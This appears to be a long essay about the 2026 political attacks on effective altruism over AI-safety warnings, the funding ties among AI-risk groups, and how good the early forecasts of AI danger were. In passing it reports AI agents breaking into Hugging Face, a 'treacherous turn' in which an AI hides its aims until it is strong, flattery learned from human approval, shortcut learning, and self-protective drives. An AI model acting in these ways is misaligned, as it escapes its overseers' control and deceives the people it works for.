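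People were already nervous about AI. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had then signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and regulation to bind any developer that wouldn't join voluntarily. According to The Free Press Journal, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would welcome a federal framework, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported independent oversight and a slower pace. Musk had called the Coxon affair a psy-op days earlier.

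Trump answered on 14 September that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience, "The whole thing is a hoax." On Truth Social he compared the fear that AI will destroy humanity to claims of Russian election interference and to his own impeachments.

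That week the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) also quotes Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, who told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump, fist raised, over the Pentagon. According to Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, the caption said the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

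Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo that circulated in the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* identifies its writer only as a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the EA network. Daniela Amodei's husband is Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder, who once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. The adviser called these ties "the Anthropic knot".

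In the memo, the adviser also accused EA of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do work on the welfare of farmed animals, including shrimp, which farms kill by the hundreds of billions each year. But Curi and Caputo point out that the adviser listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without tying any of them directly to Amodei. The adviser also exaggerated Amodei's place in the movement's history. Amodei was an early participant, but he didn't start GiveWell or the Oxford giving pledge, from which EA grew.

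The administration was less united than its posts suggested. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* describes how David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, persuaded the president in May to drop an order that would have required longer government reviews of AI models. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were unhappy and got Trump to sign a weaker version. Bessent worried about AI-led cyberattacks on banks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm about AI comes only from effective altruists.

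The campaign doesn't seem to have calmed the public. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began. A poll can't easily show whether the attacks caused that growth, because Coxon's post, the executives' warnings and the government's slogans all came within about a week.

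### The argument for knowing who is speaking

The fullest public statement of the case came from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells AI to the US military. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, published in The Free Press, Sankar (2026) called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He compared its adherents to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. On Fox News he called EA a "doomsday cult".

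Without the insults, Sankar's argument is reasonable. A few donors fund many of the organisations that warn about AI. The staff often share a moral outlook that most Americans don't hold, and the rules they propose would limit what other people may build or use. So voters have a reason to ask who funds these organisations.

Those who allege a plot can point to large sums of money. Compact's *misanthropic altruism*, a critique from July 2026, puts the 2025 spending of six EA-aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion across all their causes. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, by the pro-Trump writer Alexander Muse, makes Sacks's case more carefully than Sacks does and gives more specific figures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a vehicle for Jaan Tallinn's giving, recommended $516,000 for the advocacy group Encode AI in 2025, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million for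 the AI Futures Project. People from Encode and AI Futures were among the first to share Coxon's post. Another early sharer, Peter Wildeford, works for the AI Policy Network, and Muse doesn't explain how that group is related to the AI Policy Institute.

Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021. He had thus invested early in the company Coxon left and also funded groups that spread Coxon's warning about it. Muse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, but argues that journalists shouldn't present these groups as independent of the industry without mentioning the connection.

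The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces Humans First, a campaign that courted Trump supporters by attacking Big Tech billionaires, to a project that the Center for AI Safety had set up. Early funding came from Open Philanthropy, which is backed by a tech billionaire. Conservatives who joined the campaign to fight such billionaires might reasonably have wanted to know about that funding.

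As early as May 2025, Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence and must have an agenda. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks and his later charge that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture, in which an established company gets rules written to keep out competitors. In August 2026 he predicted that a federal testing body would become a "DMV for AI", with models queuing for approval as drivers queue for licences.

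Muse explains how this could happen. A large company can pay hundreds of lawyers to satisfy a regulator, while a two-person startup can't. Companies that release open models, which anyone can download, have a worse problem because they can't recall a model once people have copied it. If a regulator approves only models that their makers can monitor or withdraw, it has in effect banned open models.

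This is the best part of the case, and readers can check it against a bill's text, whatever they think of the sponsors. It has little to do with where the field came from. It is also hard to reconcile with the talk of a doomsday cult, because if Anthropic's researchers really expect a catastrophe, their warnings aren't a sales tactic, even if the rules they want would help their employer. Muse accepts that many are sincere but replies that sincerity doesn't entitle anyone to decide what others may build.

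In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the idea that the warnings are marketing. He argues that companies trying to spread fear wouldn't discourage their own employees from discussing it, and that worried employees wouldn't keep having to resign to speak. This is evidence against a campaign run by the companies' managers, but much weaker evidence against one run by nonprofits and friends of the people who resign.

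Sankar's history is weaker than his argument for disclosure. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes him saying that effective altruists have prophesied the end of humanity "since the early 2000s, since before AI was a thing". The EA movement did not exist in the early 2000s. He probably means Yudkowsky's institute, but it was founded to build advanced AI, and such warnings are much older.

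The people demanding to know who is speaking also have financial interests in AI. Palantir sells AI, and Sacks's firm owns stakes in Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups. When Sacks became the White House's AI "czar", the government's ethics office made the firm sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. He left that post in March 2026 to co-chair a technology advisory council. Some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. Sacks could still be right about licensing despite these interests, as Encode could be right about AI despite Tallinn's grants.

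### Following the money

After Coxon's post, several people on X began tracing the finances of those who had shared it. One was DataRepublican, an online researcher who maps connections between nonprofits. The night before releasing a map of the effective altruism network, DataRepublican described how the search began. In this account, a poster named Kevin Bass had "followed the money" to nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Others traced more grants, and the label effective altruism kept coming up.

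Researchers who work this way start with the people calling for a slowdown, follow their grants and jobs back to donors, and look for what the donors share. This can uncover real connections, but it can't show that supporters of a slowdown are unusually well connected unless someone also traces an equal number of opponents.

DataRepublican also supplied a motive. On this account, effective altruists multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and treat extinction as "negative infinity". Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, is still an infinite loss, so they need only show that the danger isn't impossible. A few philosophers worry about arguments of this form. But Hubinger put the risk at more than one in ten, which is high enough to alarm people who don't treat the loss as infinite. Effective altruists also still buy malaria nets, which they would have stopped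 doing years ago if the whole movement reasoned as DataRepublican describes.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, went further and alleged "a premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. It listed a sequence of events: the Hugging Face disclosure on 21 July, a bill in Congress two days later, the employees' letter on 28 July, a technical investigation on 26 August, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. It then looked for ties between EA and the people at each stage, counting grants, previous jobs, political donations, a conference talk, EA Forum accounts, a marriage, a shared home and a past romance.

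Some of the links are weak. The Review connects Steven Adler, who helps lead a group that supported the employees' letter, to EA through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute. It calls the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford is a leading writer in progress studies, a movement that wants faster scientific and economic growth. He has posted on the EA Forum, but in a 2021 post there he asked readers to help him find the main disagreement between their movement and his. An EA Forum account shows only that a person wanted to talk to effective altruists, perhaps to argue with them.

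The Review also states that Tallinn founded and currently leads the Future of Life Institute. He was one of its five founders, and the Review offers no evidence that he took over from the physicist Max Tegmark, another founder, who was its president for years. The third link is through Adler's colleague Page Hedley, who was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. The Review notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but FTX collapsed in November 2022, so that money predates Hedley's directorship by more than a year.

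These errors don't invalidate the overall picture. The Review reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an EA society at Exeter in 2015, and several of its other links involve EA employers and large EA donors. Many of the organisations in the story do share donors and a social circle, but that doesn't show that they are acting on a plan.

A grant shows that a donor thought the work was worth funding. It also gives the donor some influence, since the group will probably want another grant, and that is a good reason to ask how independent the group is. Attendance at a conference shows much less, and neither shows that two people agreed on what to do in September 2026.

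In a small field, ties like these appear even when nobody has planned them. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of organisations working on catastrophic AI risk have received money from one of a few EA donors. If five of them, chosen at random, comment on a news story without consulting one another, there is a 74% chance that at least four have such a tie. The Review counts even more ties than this, because it also includes the donors of a person's former employers.

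The method works just as well on the other side. Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review in 1987, and Sacks later edited it. The two worked together at PayPal, and Thiel also co-founded Palantir, where Sankar works. These connections are not evidence that Thiel arranged anything, but anyone could map them and call the September attacks a Thiel operation. Thiel was also an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, so he would appear on both maps.

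Showing coordination requires evidence that people discussed an event beforehand and agreed who would do what. There is some in Coxon's case, and it is much better evidence than any number of grants. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him at 7:46 p.m., 18 minutes before his own post. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet within 15 minutes three people had shared the post, including Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures. It is unlikely that all three came across it by chance.

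Coxon has confirmed part of this. He told his interviewer that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and those people later amplified what he said. Giving a newspaper a story in advance is common, and companies often do it for product launches.

Sacks made the more serious suggestion that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning a public exit. Muse declines to endorse this. He notes that Coxon had held a fellowship at a political-technology network and a scholarship of about $20,000 from a programme tied to Moskovitz's Good Ventures, but says that these "fit either story". Muse wants to see the messages that put the newspaper in touch with Coxon, which might show who helped with the publicity. Showing that Coxon was a plant would require messages from before he took the job.

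The Review's claim of a single effort from July to September requires still more evidence, and some events in its sequence have simpler explanations. The first bill responded to a break-in that OpenAI itself had disclosed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned. According to Zvi, Casar took up the cause after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. That is direct rationalist influence on Congress, but it came through a book that anyone could buy.

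### Critics on the left and elsewhere

Many people who dislike Trump also distrust the movement. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who called EA's beliefs "crazy" and its claims about AI safety "bullshit". In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) argued that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about. Mathur, writing for a student newspaper in London, used Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL label to explain the Pentagon's posts.

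Josh Marshall, who edits the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, groups effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism together as "ERL" and considers their popular versions a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas. It gives him "a lot of pause" that so many people predicting disaster come from this world. He adds, "But we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine." Marshall admits he lacks the knowledge to judge the danger himself. His response is to trust these messengers less and look for others before deciding, which makes sense for a reader in the same position.

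The New Republic's main objection is that EA gave Silicon Valley's billionaires a "moral permission structure", because anyone who promises to do enough good later can justify almost any fortune now. It also objects to ranking causes by cost. In its example, a programme that finds work for former prisoners costs $10,000 a week. At $2 to $5 per malaria net, and one child's life saved for every 600 nets, the same money could save between three and eight lives, so a strict effective altruist might call the jobs programme harmful. The New Republic fears that this moral arithmetic flatters the powerful. Sankar also dislikes it, but because he fears that it puts foreigners ahead of Americans. The New Republic says Thiel and Musk funded parts of the movement, and it is no less critical of the administration.

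Duncan's essay draws on material similar to the Stanford Review's but explains it very differently. He traces friendships, grants and romantic relationships across the community's institutions. He also describes a winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people, some of them employed by organisations working on AI, contemplated the end of humanity with a choir and dimming chandeliers. Yet he writes that these people "are not a secret society coordinating over dinner" and calls them "a social scene". This explains the ties better than a plot does, since friends share jobs, donors and opinions without instructions. It does not answer a question Duncan presses, about who checks the community's work when its members mostly check each other's.

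SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, is the harshest. Gyges claims that people in AI safety have long hidden how much they owe to Yudkowsky because they want officials to take them seriously. According to Gyges, Yudkowsky now advises Sanders. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. Gyges concludes that "these people shouldn't make policy". The title, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026), is an allegation about private conduct that the policy argument doesn't need, since readers can judge the *Time* proposal, and object to it, without knowing how Yudkowsky lives.

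None of these writers reaches Trump's conclusion. His administration used similar biographical facts to argue that the danger is a hoax and that the country needs no new rules. Marshall wants better-placed witnesses, Duncan wants outsiders to scrutinise the people now asking for trust, and The New Republic objects to tech oligarchs on both sides. Even Gyges allows that a proper science of AI safety might one day exist, run by somebody else. Since similar facts are used to support such different policies, the conclusions must depend mostly on each writer's view of AI or of the rich.

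### How effective altruists replied

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire the movement, replied in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) wrote that donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities that evaluators such as GiveWell recommend, and that this should save more than 340,000 lives, or roughly one for every $4,100. He compared this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. His article is a strong answer to the memo's jibe about shrimp and families, at least for readers who care about families abroad.

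Singer's argument is a weaker answer to Sankar. Singer says that effective altruists "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace, so he confirms the influence Sankar complains of and disagrees only about whether it is welcome. He also cites polls in which most Americans worry about how fast AI is developing. Those polls undercut the charge that effective altruists are out of step with the country, but they don't show whether the cause has undisclosed backers.

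Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory. In an interview for Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that it should explain them better. His organisation supports the movement without directing it, and Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the giving pledge, thinks it is good that EA has no leader. This structure makes a chain of command unlikely, but people who share donors and group chats can coordinate without one.

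Robinson also said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, because much more of EA's money has gone to global health and development for many years. This is a fair correction to officials who use "effective altruist" to mean anyone worried about AI. But Sankar's complaint depends on how much of AI safety's money comes from EA, which Robinson's comparison doesn't address. A movement could spend a tenth of its budget on AI and still pay for most of the groups that lobby on AI.

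## Rationalists and effective altruists: the early warnings as proof of foresight

Rationalists and effective altruists who are called a doomsday cult often answer that they took powerful AI seriously when hardly anyone else did, and that it then arrived. This track-record argument holds that people whose past forecasts came true deserve more trust about the future. It reverses the critics' origin argument by treating an early start in an obscure corner of the internet as a credential.

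Some people conclude from the record that outsiders should listen to this community and examine its arguments, however strange they sound. Others draw the stronger conclusion that outsiders should defer to it about what comes next, including the chance that AI will kill everyone. A good record could easily support the first conclusion without supporting the second.

### A sceptic changes his mind

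In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to the Effective Altruism Global conference. He thought of effective altruists as people who paid for malaria nets and campaigned for cage-free eggs, but most of those he met wanted to talk about AI. The main panel included Bostrom, Musk, Stuart Russell and Nate Soares. Matthews worried in an article for Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do great good for poor people and animals.

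Eleven years later Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Both groups turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. He had also distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination. In 2015 nobody had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, so the case for worrying about AI consisted mostly of such leaps.

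The people Matthews met in 2015 had bet their careers on AI becoming important, or soon did. Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic and coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of neural networks' inner workings. Amanda Askell now shapes the personality of Anthropic's model, Claude. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Matthews also cites recent forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and by April of that year investment was on course to reach $650–700 billion.

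Matthews says he now trusts "this specific community of people" much more. In practice he mostly draws the weak conclusion. He still doubts forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, but he no longer dismisses them without considering them. He compares the forecasters to the historian Edward Keenan, who thought the collectivisation of Soviet farms mattered more than the Bolshevik revolution. No other historian would have called Keenan a fool, even if they thought that view was crazy.

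Matthews discloses that he now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the field. He also admits that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to in 2015. The three he names all became prominent, and he would have had less reason to remember someone who gave up a good job for an AI project that failed. Their careers also show only that AI would matter a great deal. Matthews notes that they disagreed about its dangers then and still do, and that Askell and Shlegeris weren't yet working on AI safety full-time.

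### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2006

Old documents are a better test of foresight than the memories of old acquaintances, because nobody can revise the documents afterwards. One of the most detailed of these documents is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a book on global catastrophes.

Some of the early warnings have held up very well. Yudkowsky described a path to disaster in which AI comes about through an "accretion of working algorithms, with the researchers having no deep understanding" of how the whole system works but still believing it will be friendly. Companies now build AI systems that their own engineers can't fully explain. He also argued that faster computers would make it easier to build AI without understanding it, but would do nothing to make it safe.

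Yudkowsky illustrated another problem with a story about the US Army, which he said might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It passed their test on photographs it hadn't seen, but did no better than chance at the Pentagon. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky argued that an AI trained to make people smile could fail in the same way. It might behave well while it was weak, then fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces once it had superhuman power. No such catastrophe has happened, but researchers now often find models that have learned a shortcut instead of the task.

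Yudkowsky's smile example was aimed at the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who in 2001 had proposed training machines to value human happiness. Hibbard replied in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from rewards, with one kind of neural network. By 2004 Hibbard had changed his design so that the machine would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement, and its actions would then be rewarded according to the happiness it recognised. Companies now train chatbots in a similar way, using a second network that learns to predict human ratings. Chatbots that learn from people's approval also learn to flatter them, a characteristic failure that Yudkowsky came closer to anticipating, although Hibbard came closer to the method itself.

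Yudkowsky's worst forecast was about neural networks. Some early researchers had expected a layered network to become intelligent through backpropagation, a procedure that adjusts the network's connections to reduce its errors. He compared their wishful thinking to alchemy. He was right that their small networks weren't intelligent, but companies use backpropagation to train the systems he now fears. He repeated the remark in a later version of the chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that stacking transformer layers had taken GPT-4 further than he had thought possible, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. His defenders reply that he had doubted one generation of networks, and had always thought that a network that did work would be unsafe. That may well be true, but his forecast about the technology was still poor.

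Yudkowsky was also wrong about hardware. He called it "an extremely questionable assumption" that large computers would make AI possible, and he wrote that humanity lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI and would not need "large visible installations" like those used to enrich uranium. AI companies now build data centres that are visible from space. This mistake affected his views on policy. In 2006 he doubted that restricting supercomputers would help, partly because computers were already everywhere. By his 2023 *Time* article, he wanted governments to prevent large training runs.

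Nobody can yet tell whether his central forecast was right. He thought an AI that could improve itself might suddenly leap ahead, and compared this to the first nuclear reactor. If each improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average, the process dies out, but at 1.0006 it keeps growing. Builders who add material to a reactor slowly and steadily can therefore cross the threshold without warning. The argument is coherent, but the analogy doesn't show where the threshold for AI is, or whether there is one.

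### An AI model grades the prophets

In August 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, published a broader assessment of the early documents. The July break-in at Hugging Face prompted it, which he thought had a lot in common with what the community had been predicting since the 2000s. He asked Claude how prescient each document was and which of its claims were most clearly false or overconfident. He then told it to check its findings with a set of critical instructions and correct any problems. He didn't otherwise change the assessments or vet them.

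He chose four documents. He summed up the verdict on the first two, Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (drafted in 2013), by saying that both men were mostly right about the shape of the problem but mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. The third, Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), argued that almost any advanced goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself and gather resources. Claude found that some of these drives had since appeared, in systems quite unlike those Omohundro had expected. The fourth was a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Claude judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient of the five.

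The verdict on the 2006 chapter is fair, and the one on *Superintelligence* is broadly fair. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, and safety researchers now test models for early signs of this. But he gave a lot of space to other routes to superintelligence, such as copying a human brain into software, and very little to the kind of neural network used today.

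The scoring has obvious weaknesses, though. "The shape of the problem" is a vague forecast, which is easier to get right than a technical one. Muehlhauser picked well-known documents, so the sample leaves out the community's forgotten failures. Claude is also an odd choice to judge a conversation that included the chief executive of the company that makes it.

Human graders also have trouble judging whether predictions came true. An Open Philanthropy review of long-range forecasting describes a panel that scored technology forecasts from 1967. The panel rated the prediction of many uses for lasers among the best and that of human hibernation among the worst, but its members differed greatly on how many forecasts had come true. The futurist Ray Kurzweil once marked 102 of his own 108 predictions correct, or 94%. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which used outside graders, put his accuracy at no more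 than 50%, and the programmer Dan Luu put it at 7%. Some of that gap probably comes from grading different predictions, but much of it must come from how generously each grader read them.

### The misses

Yudkowsky's worst forecasts are older than any that Muehlhauser chose. Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who had already criticised Bostrom's arguments in an interview (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*), collected several of them in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". New members of the community were taking this very hard, and Garfinkel wanted them to know about Yudkowsky's earlier predictions.

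In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why Yudkowsky founded his institute. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected its small team to build an AI that would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". That year the institute announced Flare, a programming language for building this AI, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could, but little came of it.

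In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Robin Hanson, and MIRI published their exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a self-improving program that a small team would write after a few deep insights. Hanson asked whether he really expected the economy to grow by twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded right only for the very end of the process. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which Garfinkel thinks fits the following decade better. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

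Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. In a follow-up, he conceded that he hadn't adequately defended his main claim, that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other experienced researchers. He still saw a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, and his defenders compare the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel answers that the old forecast closely resembles the current one, and that very few 20-year-olds decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone, then found an organisation and devote years to preventing it.

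The wider community of the 1990s had a similar record. Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote *A double feature on the Extropians*, read the archive of their mailing list and was constantly surprised by how much of today's debate about AI risk its members had covered by 1996. He also reviewed predictions that seven Extropians, including the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, made in 1995 about when there would be unlimited human lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would consume asteroids. Neither exists yet, and Matthews cites the review to illustrate speculation going badly wrong. A fair judgment of the Extropians' foresight has to include these predictions as well as their early discussion of AI.

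This combination is common among futurists. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey posted on LessWrong, found that they were usually much better than respectable opinion at judging what would become possible, but tended to expect it too soon and were poor at foreseeing the details or the social effects. Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that most did badly, while Karnofsky takes a more favourable view of futurists' overall record on his blog Cold Takes. Unlike most people who cite the early AI warnings, both tried to choose forecasters without looking for the best or the worst.

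### A better set of forecasts

The community's most impressive forecast is more recent. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Kokotajlo's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2023, AI revenue covers training costs of over $100 million | Correct; OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion |
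| The US and China fight over chips in 2024 | Correct, but the fight began in 2022 |
| In 2024, models stop growing much and the chip shortage eases | Some bigger models appeared and the shortage got worse |
| In 2025, companies run models for longer, in "bureaucracies" of several copies | Correct; people now call these agent frameworks |
| In 2025, developers train agents on games such as Diplomacy | They used mathematics, coding and web research |
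| By 2026, AI propaganda splits the internet into separate political camps | Mostly wrong |
| In 2026, AI assistants arrive | Correct |
| By 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Too low; more than a billion do |

Most of these claims could have proved clearly wrong by a certain year, unlike a general warning that AI will be dangerous. Several did prove wrong, which makes the successes more convincing. Kokotajlo says he reasoned from what existing technology made possible to the obvious next step, and was lucky to get the exact years right. He also says he meant the story as a plausible path and never expected every detail to come true. He and Collier graded the essay together in a friendly interview, so a stricter judge might give it a lower grade, but probably not much lower.

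### How much a hit is worth

Many small groups make bold predictions that experts reject, and a few turn out right by luck. People then hear mostly about the groups that were right. How much a correct prediction should raise trust in a group depends on how many unskilled groups made predictions and how often such groups guess correctly.

Suppose there are 1,000 fringe groups and 1 in 20 is skilled at forecasting. Skilled groups are right 80% of the time and the others 10%, so 40 of the 50 skilled groups and 95 of the 950 unskilled ones make a correct forecast. The chance that any one of these 135 successful groups is skilled is about 30%. That is about six times the original 5%, but most of the successful groups were still lucky.

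Now suppose that all 135 make another forecast about something unrelated. On average 32 of the skilled groups and 9.5 of the lucky ones are right again, so the chance of skill among those with two hits is 32 in 41.5, or about 77%. In terms of odds, each hit multiplies the odds of skill by 8, because a skilled group is 8 times as likely to be right:

1:19 → 8:19 → 64:19

The second hit counts this much only if it is independent of the first. Suppose both forecasts follow from the assumption that AI keeps improving as companies spend more on computing. Every group whose first forecast came true, whether by skill or luck, made that assumption, so each has, say, a 90% chance of being right again. That leaves 36 skilled groups and 85.5 lucky ones, so the chance that a group with two hits is skilled is still 30%. The second hit is no further evidence of skill, because the first had already shown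 that the assumption was good.

Many of the community's recent correct predictions are not independent of one another. Aschenbrenner's investment figure follows from the assumption that spending on computing would keep growing, and so do many forecasts of better models. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had looked at Cotra's work on the growth of models and extrapolated the trend, so his successes and Cotra's partly share a source. These predictions are evidence that the people who made them reason well about trends in AI, but they shouldn't count as four or five separate proofs of foresight.

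Yudkowsky's most successful prediction is more independent of these, since AI could have improved just as fast and still been easy to understand and control. But counting the two together credits "the community" with the successes of people with nearly opposite views. The forecasters of the 2020s expected AI to advance through ever more computing power, which Yudkowsky had said in 2006 was not the key to AI.

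The calculation also has to include misses. On the same assumptions, a skilled group misses 20% of the time and an unskilled one 90%, so one clear miss lowers the chance that a group with two independent hits is skilled from 77% to 43%. An unskilled group that makes 20 unrelated predictions has an 88% chance of getting at least one right. If a reader hears only that a group got at least one of 20 such predictions right, the chance that it is skilled should rise from 5% to just under 6%.

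The starting figure of 1 in 20 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If only 1 in 200 fringe groups has skill, two independent hits raise the chance that a group is skilled to just 24%. But even that is enough for the weak conclusion that an official would be sensible to give the rationalists a hearing, because listening takes a few hours and the subject might be the survival of humanity.

### From listening to deferring

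The strong conclusion requires much more than skill at spotting neglected ideas. The community would also have to be good at estimating how likely those ideas are to be right, and its members would have to agree on the estimates, which they don't. When Garfinkel wrote his critique, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, while Yudkowsky was close to certain of it. Someone who decides to trust the people who saw AI coming still has to choose between their estimates.

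The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly to Garfinkel's post in a comment beneath it. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will make mistakes, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that people without embarrassing predictions have usually made no big claims. He thought most effective altruists should trust the general direction of Yudkowsky's thinking more than almost anyone else's, while adjusting for his overconfidence. Garfinkel replied that he accepted Yudkowsky's originality but didn't consider it a reason to adopt his probabilities. For people who already take AI seriously, he wrote, it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

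Ngo argued that the exact probabilities matter less than they seem to, because even if Yudkowsky's were double what they should be, the error would rarely change a donor's decision in a field as uncertain as AI safety.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that the differences are often much larger. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, as he guessed Yudkowsky believed, then work on preventing deadly pandemics affects humanity's survival in only 1 case in 10,000. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. A donor who moves from the first estimate to the second should value pandemic work thousands of times more.

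Ngo replied that donors shouldn't adopt Yudkowsky's estimates one question at a time, because his answers depend on one another. He turned to another of Shah's examples, an organisation that would try to solve Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could get more done. Its value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind his research are right. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks that 90% likely and Ngo 10%. A donor halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% to correct for overconfidence, gives it 30% of the weight and gives Ngo's view the rest:

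0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The organisation now looks about twice as valuable as it would if the donor had followed Ngo, and Ngo considered that a small difference.

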